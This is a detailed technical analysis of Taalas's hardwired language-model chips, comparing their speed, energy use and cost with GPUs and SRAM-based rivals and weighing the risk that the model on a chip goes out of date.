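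The two-month figure is also better understood as a target than as a past result. *Exstill*, from November 2026, still describes it as the time Taalas expects to need. HC1 is weak evidence for the figure because Taalas developed the basic chip and its first model together.

Printing a model on a chip also raises a security problem that loading it into memory doesn't. Pai points out that anyone who has the full set of masks has the model. This doesn't matter for Llama, whose weights anyone can download, but a company that keeps its weights secret would have to trust both the chip designer and the factory. Pai's suggested solutions include having one factory make the standard layers and another add the layers with the weights.

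### Other designs for hardwired models

Academic researchers had published several similar designs before Taalas showed HC1. *ROMA* (2025) describes an accelerator for phones and other devices that divides memory the same way, with the main model in ROM and the LoRA weights and KV cache in SRAM. *BitROM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) stores two weights per transistor. Each weight is −1, 0 or +1, so the chip needs no multipliers and can simply add the input, subtract it or skip it. The design also keeps the KV cache on the chip and supports adapters. Taalas was much further along than these researchers in building such a chip, as the table shows.

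| Design | Where the weights are | Weight format | Process | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taalas HC1 | Mask ROM | 3 and 6 bits | 6 nm | Working chip |
| BitROM | Mask ROM, two weights per transistor | Three values | 65 nm | Layout and simulation |
| Pai's test chips | Mask ROM, one weight per transistor | Three values | 130 nm | Submitted for manufacture, chips expected in 2027 |
| Hardwired-Neurons LPU | Upper metal wiring | 4 bits | 5 nm | Layout and simulation |

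Pai estimates that a 7-nanometre chip with 2.08 billion three-valued weights and a cache for 4,096 tokens would take up about 300 square millimetres, or 143 per billion weights. HC1 takes up 102 per billion, even though its weights have more bits. Pai's figure comes from a model of the manufacturing process and could be off by about a fifth, but the difference still suggests that Taalas has an unusually compact memory cell, has left little room for the cache, or both.

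The most ambitious of the academic designs is the Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Unit by Liu and colleagues, most of whom work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They designed it for GPT-oss 120B, an OpenAI model with about 120 billion weights, fifteen times as many as Llama 3.1 8B. They calculated that giving each weight its own multiplying circuit would take 176,000 square millimetres of silicon, split across more than 200 different chips. Each chip would need its own set of masks, and the masks would cost about $6 billion in total.

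Their solution also relies on a 4-bit weight having only 16 possible values, but it adds before multiplying, the reverse of the order in the reconstruction of Taalas's method above. For each output, the chip has 16 regions, one per value. Metal wires carry every input to the region for its weight. Each region adds up its inputs and multiplies the total by its value. One multiplication per region is enough because *ax* + *ay* equals *a*(*x* + *y*). In this model each output depends on 2,880 inputs, so 16 multiplications replace 2,880. The weights exist only as the routes of the wires, and the transistors underneath are identical everywhere.

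This reduces the design to 16 chips of 827 square millimetres each. All the chips share 60 of their 70 masks, including the most expensive, which cuts the estimated cost of the masks from $480 million to $65 million. Liu and colleagues put the custom wiring in four upper metal layers, where the features are larger and the masks cheaper. They also propose storing part-finished wafers and adding the weights later. Taalas changes fewer layers but also confines the model to the wiring, for the same reason.

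The academic design fits about 9 million weights into each square millimetre, and HC1 fits about 10 million. Each of the academic design's 16 chips has 320 megabytes of SRAM for the KV cache, and any overflow goes into HBM beside the chip. This allows longer texts than HC1 can handle, but it requires the expensive memory that Taalas set out to avoid.

Liu and colleagues used commercial design software to lay out a single chip and estimate its power use, and they simulated the performance of all 16 together. They did not build any chips. The simulated system generates 249,960 tokens a second, which they report as 5,555 times the speed of an Nvidia H100 running the same model. That ratio implies that the H100 produced only 45 tokens a second in their test, far below its potential speed, so the comparison greatly exaggerates the advantage of hardwiring. GPT-oss 120B uses about 5 billion of its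 weights for each token, or roughly 2.6 GB at 4 bits. By the memory calculation for the H200, an H100 could therefore reach up to about 1,300 tokens a second for a single user, and more in total with a batch.

The simulated speed is also a total across many users. The 16 chips work like an assembly line. Each of the model's 36 layers has six stages, and every stage can process a different user's token at the same time, so the chips can serve 216 users at once. At that load, each user gets about 1,160 tokens a second, compared with the 17,000 that Taalas reports for one user of a much smaller model.

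## How much faster are Taalas chips than Nvidia GPUs?

For a single user, HC1 generates text about 73 times as fast as an Nvidia H200 running the same model with 16-bit weights, and roughly 18 times as fast if the H200 also uses small, 4-bit weights. HC1 may have no advantage in the total text each chip produces, because an H200 can serve hundreds of people at once. It still uses less energy per token than a busy H200, probably by a factor of two to six. Coverage from 2026 includes much larger numbers, some of which compare HC1 with something other than a GPU.

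### Where the published figures come from

The figure of 17,000 tokens a second comes from Taalas's own laboratory. According to the chart notes in Bajic's launch post, the test used a prompt and an answer of about 1,000 tokens each. The chart shows the speed for one user. ITdaily's *28 times faster than Nvidia B200* gives the exact result as 16,960, which Taalas states as "over 17k" on its product page. Some later reports left out the words "per user". SiliconANGLE, for example, wrote in August that HC1 served the model at close to 17,000 tokens per second, which readers could mistake for the chip's total output.

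SiliconANGLE also reported that Taalas had claimed 73 times the speed of an H200 at a tenth of the power. The text of the launch post doesn't make this claim, but the speed ratio follows from its chart. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* puts the H200 at around 230 tokens a second for one user, and dividing the Taalas chip's 16,960 by 73 gives 232. According to heise online, the H200 speed is Nvidia's own baseline figure, but the chart's note, "Nvidia Baseline (H200), B200 measured by Taalas", could also mean that Taalas measured both GPUs.

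Reports differ on the speed of the B200, a newer and faster Nvidia GPU. ITdaily reports 594 tokens a second, which would make HC1 28 times as fast, while Notebookcheck reports 353, which would make it 48 times as fast. Both could be real measurements taken with different settings. The B200's memory delivers about 8,000 GB a second, so with 16 GB of weights it can write at most 500 tokens a second for one user. The 353 figure is plausible under that limit, but reaching 594 would require smaller weights or a method such as speculative decoding.

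Bajic's main claim in the launch post was the more modest "nearly 10X faster than the current state of the art". The fastest rival in the chart is Cerebras, not Nvidia, at 1,936 tokens a second, which makes the actual ratio 8.8. In August The Register wrote, in an article that Autobound (2026) reproduces, that Taalas's method promises to boost inference performance by "an order of magnitude or more". That holds if it means the speed one user gets compared with a GPU. It slightly overstates the advantage over Cerebras, and HC1's published figures don't support it for total output.

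The largest claim, that Taalas's chips can produce results thousands of times faster than GPUs, has no support. Kwon (2026), in *AMD, AI 추론용 맞춤칩 스타트업 '탈라스' 인수…엔비디아 추격*, attributed it to Taalas, citing CNBC and other foreign media. Even 2,000 times the H200's speed for one user would be about 466,000 tokens a second, or 27 times what Taalas measured. The claim may have started as Bajic's statement about how slow off-chip DRAM is, but faster memory access doesn't speed up the whole model by the same factor, because the chip still has to do the arithmetic.

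### One user on each chip

The H200's 233 tokens a second is believable. It is almost 80 percent of the roughly 300 that the GPU's memory bandwidth allows, so Taalas did not make its own chip look better by comparing it with a badly configured GPU.

But the comparison pairs HC1's heavily rounded weights with a GPU running the original 16-bit ones. If the H200 used 8-bit weights, which usually reduce quality very little, and stayed equally close to its memory limit, it would generate about 466 tokens a second, and HC1 would be 36 times as fast. With 4-bit weights, the H200 would reach about 930 tokens a second, and HC1 would be 18 times as fast. A real GPU would probably be somewhat slower, because some delays don't shrink with the weights. Since HC1 stores many of its weights in only 3 bits, a 4-bit model on the GPU would probably answer at least as well.

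| Weights on the H200 | Tokens per second for one user | HC1's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 233 (published) | 73 times |
| 8 bits | about 466 (estimated) | 36 times |
| 4 bits | about 930 (estimated) | 18 times |

An operator could speed up the GPU further with speculative decoding or by splitting the model across several GPUs. Even so, an 18-fold difference is large enough to change how people use a model. At 4 bits, the H200 would need about 21 seconds to write the 20,000 tokens in a coding agent's task, while HC1 would need 1.2 seconds if the text fit in its memory.

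### All users together

Taalas's chart compares only per-user speeds. Few operators would give a whole H200 to one person, so total output across a batch is a fairer measure for a service with many customers. The H200's maximum total output on the same test can be calculated from its memory bandwidth and arithmetic speed.

Suppose 400 users each send a prompt of 1,000 tokens and receive an answer of 1,000. While the GPU writes the answers, the average conversation is 1,500 tokens long and its cache takes up 197 MB. The caches total 79 GB and the weights 16 GB, so the GPU must read 95 GB to write one token for each user. This takes 19.7 milliseconds, so the complete answers take 19.7 seconds. Reading the 400 prompts takes another 6.5 seconds of arithmetic. In total, the GPU writes 400,000 tokens in 26.2 seconds, or about 15,300 a second.

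Using 8 bits for both the weights and the caches halves the data the GPU has to read and roughly doubles its arithmetic speed, so the limit doubles to about 30,600. The table also includes a smaller batch of 32 users. Apart from the single-user speeds, these figures are calculated upper limits, and a real H200 would produce less. The energy column assumes that the H200 draws its full 700 watts and HC1 draws 200.

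| Chip and load | Tokens per second per user | Total tokens per second | Joules per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200, 1 user, 16 bits | 233 | 233 | 3.0 |
| H200, 32 users, 16 bits | 194 | 6,200 | 0.11 |
| H200, 400 users, 16 bits | 38 | 15,300 | 0.046 |
| H200, 400 users, 8 bits | 76 | 30,600 | 0.023 |
| HC1, 1 user | 17,000 | 17,000 | 0.012 |

By these figures, HC1 produces about as much text per second for one user as an H200 could at most produce for 400 users combined with 16-bit weights. With 8-bit weights, the H200's combined limit is higher than HC1's measured speed. But HC1 is much faster for each user. Its one user gets 17,000 tokens a second, while each of the H200's 400 users gets at most 38 with 16-bit weights or 76 with 8-bit weights.

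This assumes that HC1 can't produce more than 17,000 tokens a second by serving several users together. The Next Platform says HC1 needs no batching to respond quickly, but batching might still raise its total. If each of the model's 32 layers has its own arithmetic circuits, most of those circuits are idle while one layer works. The chip could then use the idle layers to process other users' tokens, as in the assembly line that Liu and colleagues designed. Taalas has not said whether HC1 can do this.

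The chip's small memory limits how many conversations it could run at once, and therefore its total speed. At 16 bits per number, the memory can hold caches for at most about 7,000 tokens, enough for three conversations of 2,000 tokens each. If all three ran at full speed, they would produce at most 51,000 tokens a second in total. Storing the caches in 4 bits would make room for up to 14 conversations, raising the maximum to about 240,000 tokens a second.

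A cost estimate suggests that the true total is near the bottom of this range. The newsletter article *Taalas HC1*, whose author worked for Taalas as a contractor, puts the cost of HC1's output at about $0.0075 per million tokens. At 17,000 tokens a second, a million tokens take 59 seconds, so the card would cost about 46 cents an hour to own and run. If HC1's total output were ten times as high, the same cost per token would imply $4.60 an hour, almost twice the roughly $2.50 that Yuan and Long's estimates imply for each H100 in an eight-GPU server. That is hard to reconcile with Taalas's claim that HC1 is far cheaper to build than its rivals, but a total of two or three times 17,000 tokens a second would still be consistent with it.

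The cost estimate is also a better guide to what HC1 might save a busy operator. At $2.50 an hour, an H200 with 400 users would produce a million tokens for about 4.5 cents at 16 bits and 2.3 cents at 8 bits. HC1 would cost a third to a sixth as much, or even less by comparison if the GPU fell well short of its limit. The Next Platform, which saw a Taalas chart of throughput, latency and cost, also concluded that the company was showing much lower costs than a B200's. All of HC1's cost figures come from Taalas or people who have worked with it, and the company had not announced a price at launch.

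Counting the time taken to read prompts (prefill) could shift the comparison in the GPU's favour. The H200's totals above include prefill, but benchmarks of writing speed normally start counting when the answer begins. An H200 can read up to about 62,000 prompt tokens a second. The launch post gives no prefill speed for HC1. If HC1 has to read a prompt one token at a time, as fast as it writes, a 1,000-token prompt would take 59 milliseconds, as long as a 1,000-token answer. Its output over the whole exchange would then be about 8,500 tokens a second. No user would notice the delay, but the operator would get half as many answers from the card.

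### A tenth of whose power?

The claim about power is harder to trace. Bajic wrote that the chip achieves its speed while "consuming 10X less power", in the same sentence that compares it with the state of the art. CNX Software took this as a comparison with Cerebras's chip. heise online took it as a comparison with ordinary inference on GPUs, and SiliconANGLE attached it to the H200. None of these fits the published power figures well:

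- One HC1 card draws about 200 watts and an H200 up to 700, so the card uses 29 percent as much.
- A server with ten HC1 cards draws 2,500 watts, according to The Next Platform. A server with eight H200s can draw about 10,000, so the ratio is a quarter.
- heise online gives the power of Cerebras's wafer-sized chip as 15,000 watts. The ten-card server uses a sixth of that and a single card uses a seventy-fifth.

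The newsletter article lists the power of one HC1 card as about 250 watts, not 200. The higher figure is probably the server's 2,500 watts divided by ten, which would include a share of the power used by the ordinary processors, fans and power supplies.

Energy per token is a more useful measure than power because it accounts for how much work each chip does. For one user, an H200 at 700 watts uses 3 joules per token and HC1 uses 0.012, about 250 times less. This exaggerates the difference a little, since a GPU whose arithmetic units are mostly waiting for data doesn't draw its full power. With 400 users, HC1's advantage is about four times at 16 bits and two times at 8 bits. Including each chip's share of the server's power raises the advantage to between three and six times. It would be greater still if HC1 can serve several users at full speed.

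A tenth would be about right for energy per token if the H200 served 32 users with 16-bit weights. That is a reasonable way to run a GPU when users want fast answers, but there is no sign that Taalas calculated its figure this way. SiliconANGLE's two claims together would also mean that the chip generated 73 times as much text with a tenth of the power, and so used 730 times less energy per token. That is nearly three times the advantage that Taalas's own figures give for a single user.

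### What outsiders have tested

No independent laboratory had published a measurement of HC1 when Taalas launched it, as heise online pointed out in February. In August, Futurum still described the speed and power figures as company claims that had not been independently validated. The Next Platform reproduced a chart with results from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI services, but noted that Taalas ran the HC1 test itself.

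Outsiders have used the public chatbot, which displays its speed after each answer. CNX Software asked it ordinary questions and saw around 15,000 to 16,000 tokens a second. heise online saw almost 16,000. When CNX Software asked for a 100-page book about the meaning of life, the chatbot returned a 14-chapter outline and displayed a time of 0.064 seconds and a speed of 15,651 tokens a second. Those figures imply that the outline was about 1,000 tokens long, the same length as the answers in Taalas's own test. The speed was 8 percent lower than the company's figure.

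CNX Software also asked "what is 2+2?" and reported a speed of "19.997 tokens/s". This must mean 19,997, with a point to separate the thousands, because 20 tokens a second would be slower than a GPU. The result is weak evidence of the chip's speed because the answer needs only a few tokens. With so few, a timing error of a few millionths of a second per token changes the result by thousands of tokens a second.

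These speeds come from the chatbot's own counter, so they are not fully independent. An outsider can't easily check them with a stopwatch, because a message can take longer than 0.064 seconds to cross an ocean and back. But an H200 at 233 tokens a second would need more than four seconds to write the outline, a difference anyone can see. The developer Simon Willison decided against posting a video of the chatbot because it was so fast that "it would look more like a screenshot" (*Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, 2026). The demonstration is good evidence that HC1 is far faster for one user than an ordinary GPU service, but weaker evidence for the exact speed.

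The prompts that CNX Software describes were also only a sentence long. A long prompt would be a harder test because HC1 has limited SRAM. Testers can't use the chatbot to measure how much power the chip uses or how many users one card can serve before it slows down. They would need a card and a power meter, or at least Taalas's cooperation.

### The same model on Cerebras and Groq hardware

Chips that keep the weights in SRAM can serve each user at speeds that are impossible for chips that rely on HBM, such as Nvidia's GPUs, according to SemiAnalysis' *Cerebras Faster Tokens Please*. For buyers who will pay more for speed, these SRAM chips are HC1's closest competitors. heise online lists the following speeds for Llama 3.1 8B, including that of SambaNova, another American maker of AI chips. Artificial Analysis measured all of them except Taalas's own.

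| System | Tokens per second per user | HC1's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Taalas HC1 | 16,960 | |
| Cerebras | 1,936 | 9 times |
| SambaNova | 916 | 19 times |
| Groq | 609 | 28 times |

The Cerebras figure has stood up to outside testing for longer than Taalas's. When Cerebras launched its service in August 2024, it advertised 1,800 tokens a second for this model. *Cerebras Inference* (Willison, 2024) reports a response from the company's chatbot at 1,833, and Artificial Analysis measured more than 1,800 at the time. Artificial Analysis's chief executive said in a statement that TechPowerUp published that the answers matched the quality of Meta's original 16-bit model. HC1's answers don't, so some of its ninefold lead over Cerebras comes at the expense of quality.

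Test conditions may also account for some of the lead. Artificial Analysis tests commercial services over the internet while other customers are using them. Taalas tested HC1 in its own laboratory, presumably with no other users. The chatbot's speed of 15,000 to 16,000 tokens a second suggests that HC1 doesn't lose much speed in public use, although nobody outside the company knows how many people were sharing each card.

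HC1 takes 59 microseconds per token, compared with about 517 for Cerebras. Memory bandwidth can't explain the difference, because a Cerebras wafer has enough to read this model's weights more than a million times a second but generates fewer than 2,000 tokens a second. Once the weights are close to the arithmetic circuits, other delays account for most of the time, such as moving results across the chip and waiting for one layer to finish before the next begins. These delays are probably shorter on HC1 because it is a much smaller piece of silicon and its data always takes the same route.

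The table also doesn't show how much hardware each system needs. HC1 reaches its speed with one chip that draws about 200 watts. Cerebras uses an entire wafer, and Groq would need about 70 of its original chips. Both can share that hardware among many users and later load a different model, so their speed for one user understates what a customer gets for the money.

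## Can hardwired chips run the largest models?

Hardwired chips could in principle run the largest models if Taalas divides each model among dozens of chips, but the only evidence so far is a simulation. HC1, the one Taalas chip with public results, holds 8 billion weights. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) tests DeepSeek V4, an open Chinese model with 1.6 trillion weights, 200 times as many. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) reviews ten releases from the first two months of the year, including Ling 2.5 1T, a trillion-weight model from China's Ant Group. At 8 billion weights per chip, a trillion weights would take 125 chips.

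### HC2, the second generation

Taalas plans to address the gap with a denser chip called HC2. Paresh Kharya, the company's vice president of products, told The Next Platform in February 2026 that the next generation could hold up to 20 billion weights per chip, and that even models with trillions of weights would need only a "few tens of chips". At 20 billion weights per chip, a model with one trillion weights would need 50 chips, DeepSeek V4 would need 80, and a model with two trillion weights would need 100, so Kharya's description is accurate only for models with close to one trillion weights.

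HC2 also replaces HC1's custom 3-bit and 6-bit weights with a standard 4-bit floating-point format, which Bajic says addresses the loss of quality. The usual 4-bit floating-point format allows the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each positive or negative, and each small group of weights shares a scaling factor. The values are closer together near zero, where most weights lie. Some developers now publish 4-bit versions of their models, and if HC2 uses the same format as the developer, Taalas can build those weights into the chip without rounding them again.

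Sources disagree about the schedule. In his launch post, Bajic promised a mid-sized reasoning model on the HC1 platform in spring 2026, then a frontier model (one near the leading edge) on HC2, with deployment "planned for winter". The Next Platform expected a 20-billion-weight Llama on one chip by summer and a frontier model across many cards by the end of the year. In February, SiliconANGLE (2026) treated the 20-billion-weight chip and HC2 as separate products. In August, however, The Register reported, in an article reproduced by Autobound, that HC2 itself would hold 20 billion weights and was "due out this summer". Kharya also described 20 billion as the next generation's capacity, which supports The Register's figure. Bajic's post is the better guide to the date because it comes from the company.

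By early December 2026, neither Taalas nor AMD appears to have shown a working HC2 in public. LeMagIT's *Puces IA : AMD consolide son offre avec les puces de Taalas* (2026), published on 20 November, mentions only HC1 in its summary. HC2 has therefore missed The Register's summer date but could still meet Bajic's winter date.

### Dividing a model among chips

Taalas plans to connect the chips by pipelining. Each chip holds a few consecutive layers of the model, runs a token through them and passes the result to the next chip. The last chip's output determines the next token, which then goes to the first chip.

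Very little data has to move between chips. DeepSeek R1, an earlier DeepSeek model with 671 billion weights, represents each token as 7,168 numbers, or about 14 kilobytes at 16 bits each. Generating one user's text at 12,000 tokens a second would send about 170 megabytes a second across each link. The fifth version of PCI Express, the standard connection for cards in a server, can carry about 64 gigabytes a second. The Next Platform also reports that ordinary PCI Express is fast enough to connect HC cards.

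The delay before each transfer matters more than the bandwidth. Suppose a link takes 1 microsecond to start delivering data and another 0.2 to deliver 14 kilobytes. With 50 chips, each token requires 50 transfers, including the return to the first chip, which take about 60 microseconds in total. HC1 takes about that long to produce a token of Llama 3.1 8B. Even if the chips did their calculations instantly, one user could get at most about 16,000 tokens a second. Transfers between servers would take longer.

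A pipeline with only one user is mostly idle, like the assembly line that Liu and colleagues designed. To keep 50 chips busy, the operator needs tokens from at least 50 users moving through them at once. Users don't slow each other down much until the pipeline is full, which is an advantage over batching on a GPU.

Each chip in a pipeline holds a different part of the model, so the chips aren't interchangeable. A trillion-weight model would require 50 versions of the chip, each with its own two custom metal layers. If one card fails, the whole pipeline stops until the operator replaces the card with one that holds the same part of the model or switches to a spare pipeline.

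### The simulation of DeepSeek R1

The newsletter article *Taalas HC1* reports a simulated speed of about 12,000 tokens a second per user for DeepSeek R1, at 7.6 cents per million tokens. Zuhair, in *This new AI chipmaker Taalas hard wires AI models into silicon*, puts the number of chips at 30 and writes that Taalas has "already done this". If that count is correct, Taalas can't have done it, because each chip would have to hold more than 22 billion weights, nearly three times HC1's capacity, and Taalas had not yet built its denser chip.

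The structure of R1 may explain why Taalas chose 30 chips. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) describes 61 layers, of which 58 are large mixture-of-experts layers and three are much smaller dense ones. Each large layer has about 11.5 billion weights. At two per chip, the large layers would fill 29 chips, and one more chip could hold everything else. But two large layers have about 23 billion weights, more than the 20 billion per chip that Taalas has announced. At 20 billion per chip, the model would need at least 34 chips, and some layers would have to be split between two chips.

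The simulated speed is ambitious but not absurd. At 12,000 tokens a second, the system has 83 microseconds per token. With the link delays assumed above, 30 crossings take about 37 microseconds. That leaves 46 microseconds for 61 layers, or less than 0.8 microseconds per layer. HC1 takes about 1.8 microseconds per layer, and R1's layers require more work. HC2 would therefore have to process each layer more than twice as fast as HC1, or Taalas would need faster links than ordinary PCI Express. Bajic promises "even faster execution" from HC2 but gives no figure.

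No programmable chip comes close to that speed. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reports that Jalapeño, OpenAI's own inference chip, generates more than 700 tokens a second for a single user of R1. The HC2 system would be up to 17 times as fast. Jalapeño already exists, while HC2's speed comes from a simulation, but HC2 would still be several times as fast if it reached only half the simulated speed.

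The cost advantage is less certain. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B200* measures 4,610 tokens a second per Nvidia B200 when each user gets 50 tokens a second, at a cost of 10 cents per million tokens. Taalas's 7.6 cents would be only a quarter less. But the test used prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000, and if the 10 cents is an average over both, the cost per answer token could be up to nine times as high. A fair comparison would require knowing the prompt and answer lengths in Taalas's simulation.

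Taalas also seems to assume several simultaneous users in its estimate. The cost figures for HC1 imply about 46 cents an hour per card, or $13.80 an hour for 30 cards. To reach 7.6 cents per million tokens, the system would have to generate about 50,000 tokens a second, enough to serve four users at full speed. If HC2 cards cost more to run than HC1 cards, the system would need more users to reach that price.

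### The KV cache

Each of those users needs a KV cache in SRAM. With pipelining, each chip stores the cache only for its own layers, so the chips' SRAM adds up. Taalas has not published how much SRAM HC2 has, but the academic design by Liu and colleagues has 320 MB per chip, which is a reasonable figure for an estimate. At that size, 30 chips would have 9.6 GB in total.

How much text fits in 9.6 GB depends heavily on the model. R1 uses multi-head latent attention, which *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), DeepSeek's own paper on its hardware, presents as one of the model's main innovations. R1 stores keys and values in compressed form, which takes 576 numbers per layer for each token, or about 70 kilobytes across all 61 layers at 16 bits. The 30 chips could hold about 137,000 tokens, enough for 68 conversations of 2,000 tokens, four of 32,000 or one of 128,000.

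Llama 3.1 405B, an older dense model from Meta, needs about 516 kilobytes of memory for each token it stores. The model would fit on 21 HC2 chips, but with the same SRAM per chip, those chips could store only about 13,000 tokens across all users. One coding agent could use all of that by reading a few large files.

Long texts would also slow the system down, even when their cache fits in memory, because R1 has to read the whole cache for each new token. At 128,000 tokens, the cache takes up 147 megabytes per layer. If HC2's SRAM delivered 80 terabytes a second, like the Groq chip described earlier, reading the cache would add about 1.8 microseconds per layer, or 112 microseconds per token. The simulated speed would fall from 12,000 tokens a second to about 5,100. That is still very fast, but one user's cache would fill nearly all the memory.

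Adding SRAM leaves less space on the chip for the weights. *RPU* (2026), a paper that proposes a different inference chip, criticises Cerebras and Groq for using SRAM as main memory because its low density drives up power use. NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPX system has the same problem and relies on GPUs beside it for long texts and part of the attention step. AMD could similarly pair Taalas's chips with its own GPUs, though data would then have to move between chips more often.

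### Silicon for experts that are mostly idle

Mixture-of-experts has become the dominant design for large language models, according to Kim, Yoo and Kim (2026). It replaces the large tables in a layer with many smaller sets of weights, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Each large layer of R1 has one shared expert and 256 others, by Aleph Alpha's count. R1 uses the shared expert and eight of the others to produce each token, so only about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights are involved.

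For a single user, the mixture-of-experts design helps a GPU far more than it helps a hardwired chip. The GPU needs enough HBM to store all the weights, but it reads only 37 billion of them per token, 18 times fewer than in a dense model of the same size. The hardwired system gains little because it already avoids fetching weights from memory. It also still needs silicon for all 671 billion weights, since an expert used for one token in 32 takes up as much space as one used for every token.

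Serving many users at once removes much of the GPU's advantage, because different tokens need different experts. If R1's router chose experts evenly, a batch of 32 tokens would use about 64 percent of the experts in a layer, and a batch of 64 about 87 percent. The GPU would then have to read most of the model at every step, even though each expert would process only two tokens on average in the batch of 64. Kim and colleagues describe this effect, and also find that speculative decoding works less well on mixture-of-experts models because the GPU has to load experts even for drafted tokens that it then rejects. Hardwired experts avoid both problems because their weights are already in the silicon.

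The hardwired system would still need a lot of silicon. If HC2 is the same size as HC1, 50 chips would cover 40,750 square millimetres, slightly less than one Cerebras wafer. They would hold 500 GB of weights, compared with 44 GB of SRAM on the wafer. But four H200s could also store 500 GB in HBM, with about 60 GB left for caches, using less than a tenth as much processor silicon. The four GPUs would be far slower for each user, so the hardwired system makes sense only if customers will pay for speed or if enough customers share the system.

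The savings on HBM partly make up for the extra silicon. Fifty hardwired chips would replace 500 GB of this scarce, expensive memory, except for whatever the caches need. They would also save power, since *RPU* estimates that GPUs such as the H100 use 30 to 40 percent of their power budget for memory interfaces.

Idle experts take up silicon but use relatively little energy, because a digital circuit uses most of its power when its transistors switch and leaks only a small current when idle. Mask ROM also keeps its contents without power, so a chip could in theory turn off the experts it isn't using, if it could turn them back on within a fraction of a microsecond. Taalas has not said whether HC2 does this.

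Leakage and idle chips could still raise the energy used per token when there are few users. If 30 cards each drew HC1's 200 watts all the time, serving one user at 12,000 tokens a second would use 0.5 joules per token, about 40 times as much as on HC1. With 30 users at that speed, the figure would fall to 0.017 joules. The actual figure for one user would be lower than 0.5 because idle chips draw less power than busy ones, but a large hardwired model still needs many users to be efficient, as a GPU does.

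### Models that fit on a few chips

Smaller models avoid most of these difficulties, and they have improved enough to be useful. The table shows how many chips some open models from 2025 and 2026 would need just to store their weights.

| Model | Weights | HC1 chips | HC2 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige 4.1 3B | 3 billion | 1 | 1 |
| Sarvam 30B | 30 billion | 4 | 2 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 31.6 billion | 4 | 2 |
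| Sarvam 105B | 105 billion | 14 | 6 |
| GPT-oss 120B | about 120 billion | 15 | 6 |

Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a mixture-of-experts model from Nvidia, is probably the best candidate. AINews' *How to steal a Reasoning Trace* describes it as a model for agents that run continuously, a job where speed matters and the output often goes to other software. Artificial Analysis rates it about level with GPT-oss 120B, which has nearly four times as many weights. Nvidia publishes a 4-bit version, and running the model on two HC2 chips would add only two link crossings per token.

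The same model also runs quickly on ordinary hardware because it uses only 3.6 billion weights per token. Before the model's release, Artificial Analysis measured a median speed of nearly 670 tokens a second, almost three times an H200's speed with Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits. If two HC2 chips matched HC1's 17,000 tokens a second, they would be about 25 times as fast as that median, a smaller lead than the 73 times in Taalas's comparison with the H200. The model accepts up to a million tokens of text, and a buyer who needs that much would have to check how much fits in the chips' SRAM.

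## What happens when the model on the chip becomes outdated?

A company can't load a newer model onto a hardwired chip, so when a better model appears, it must buy new chips or keep using the old model. Whether it can afford this depends mainly on how long customers stay with a model and how much extra they will pay for speed. In the worked example below, if the company has to match GPU prices, the chip never recovers its cost, because the price of equally good answers falls too quickly. If the company can charge what Cerebras does for fast answers, the chip recovers its cost in a few months.

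### The case against a fixed model

The Register wrote in August 2026, in the article that Autobound reproduces, that "once the chips are deployed you're stuck with that model." It noted that new models were appearing almost monthly and that any change much bigger than an adapter would require new chips. The Next Web's *‘No one-size-fits-all’* repeats The Register's warning to buyers: "You better really love that model."

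A company with GPUs can download a new open model and run it the same day on hardware it already owns. A hardwired chip therefore has to compete with GPUs running the best model available, which may be better than the chip's model and also run faster on GPUs. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning is far stronger than Llama 3.1 8B, yet it runs on ordinary hardware at almost three times the speed that an H200 reaches with Llama. HC1's lead can therefore shrink even if GPUs don't improve.

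XPU.pub's *Taalas Technology to Boost AMD AI Performance and Efficiency* concludes that the gains from hardwiring generally "aren't worth the obsolescence risk", except in devices that rarely need updates. In February, heise online questioned whether hardwiring could be economical if every new model needs its own silicon. The developer Simon Willison noticed that HC1's model dated from July 2024 and guessed that Taalas needed "quite a long lead time" for new models.

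AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, seems to accept the objection for most of the market. Kwon reports that in July 2026, weeks before AMD announced the deal, Su predicted that GPUs would remain the majority of AI chips because they can adapt to new models.

### A new model in two months

Taalas's main answer is that it can put a new model into silicon in two months, because only two metal layers change. The Next Platform reports that the two months include making the cards, but SiliconANGLE calls this the tape-out time, which would exclude manufacturing. Manufacturing could add about three months.

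The best test of the claim is the second model on HC1's basic chip, a reasoning model that Bajic expected in spring 2026. In August, XPU.pub and Kwon still described only the Llama chip as finished. The sale to AMD would have been a good occasion to show a second chip, so its absence is some evidence that the process takes longer than Taalas hoped. But Taalas may instead have had a working chip and kept it private during the negotiations.

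Taalas used its public inference service partly to demonstrate its cycle time before approaching the largest cloud companies, according to TBPN Digest's *Taalas raises $169M to embed AI models directly into silicon* (2026), a summary of an interview with Bajic. In August, Futurum still listed the two-month figure among the claims that need confirmation in production.

Even a two-month wait is expensive when AI improves this quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, an answer of the same quality costs 35 percent less after two months and 66 percent less after five.

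Buyers who test a model before ordering chips will lose more time. The Register speculated that AMD's customers might first test a model on GPUs and move it to Taalas chips once they were satisfied. This reduces the risk of hardwiring a bad model. But if testing takes three months and making the chips takes two, the model will be at least five months old when the chips arrive.

### What a replacement costs

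Paresh Kharya of Taalas told The Next Platform that training a model costs 100 times as much as getting a customised chip for it "in reasonable volumes". The article mentions training costs in the billions of dollars. At Kharya's ratio, replacement chips would cost $10 million for each billion spent on training. He did not say how many chips this would buy.

Mask costs for the academic design by Liu and colleagues allow a rough check of Kharya's ratio. The total is $480 million for 16 full sets of masks, or $65 million with most masks shared, which implies that the ten custom masks for each chip cost about $2.3 million, or $230,000 per mask. If Taalas needs one mask at that price for each of its two layers, the masks for a new model on a single chip would cost about half a million dollars. For a trillion-weight model on 50 different HC2 chips, they would cost about $23 million. That is a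 hundredth of $2.3 billion, so Kharya's ratio is plausible for the masks of a very large model.

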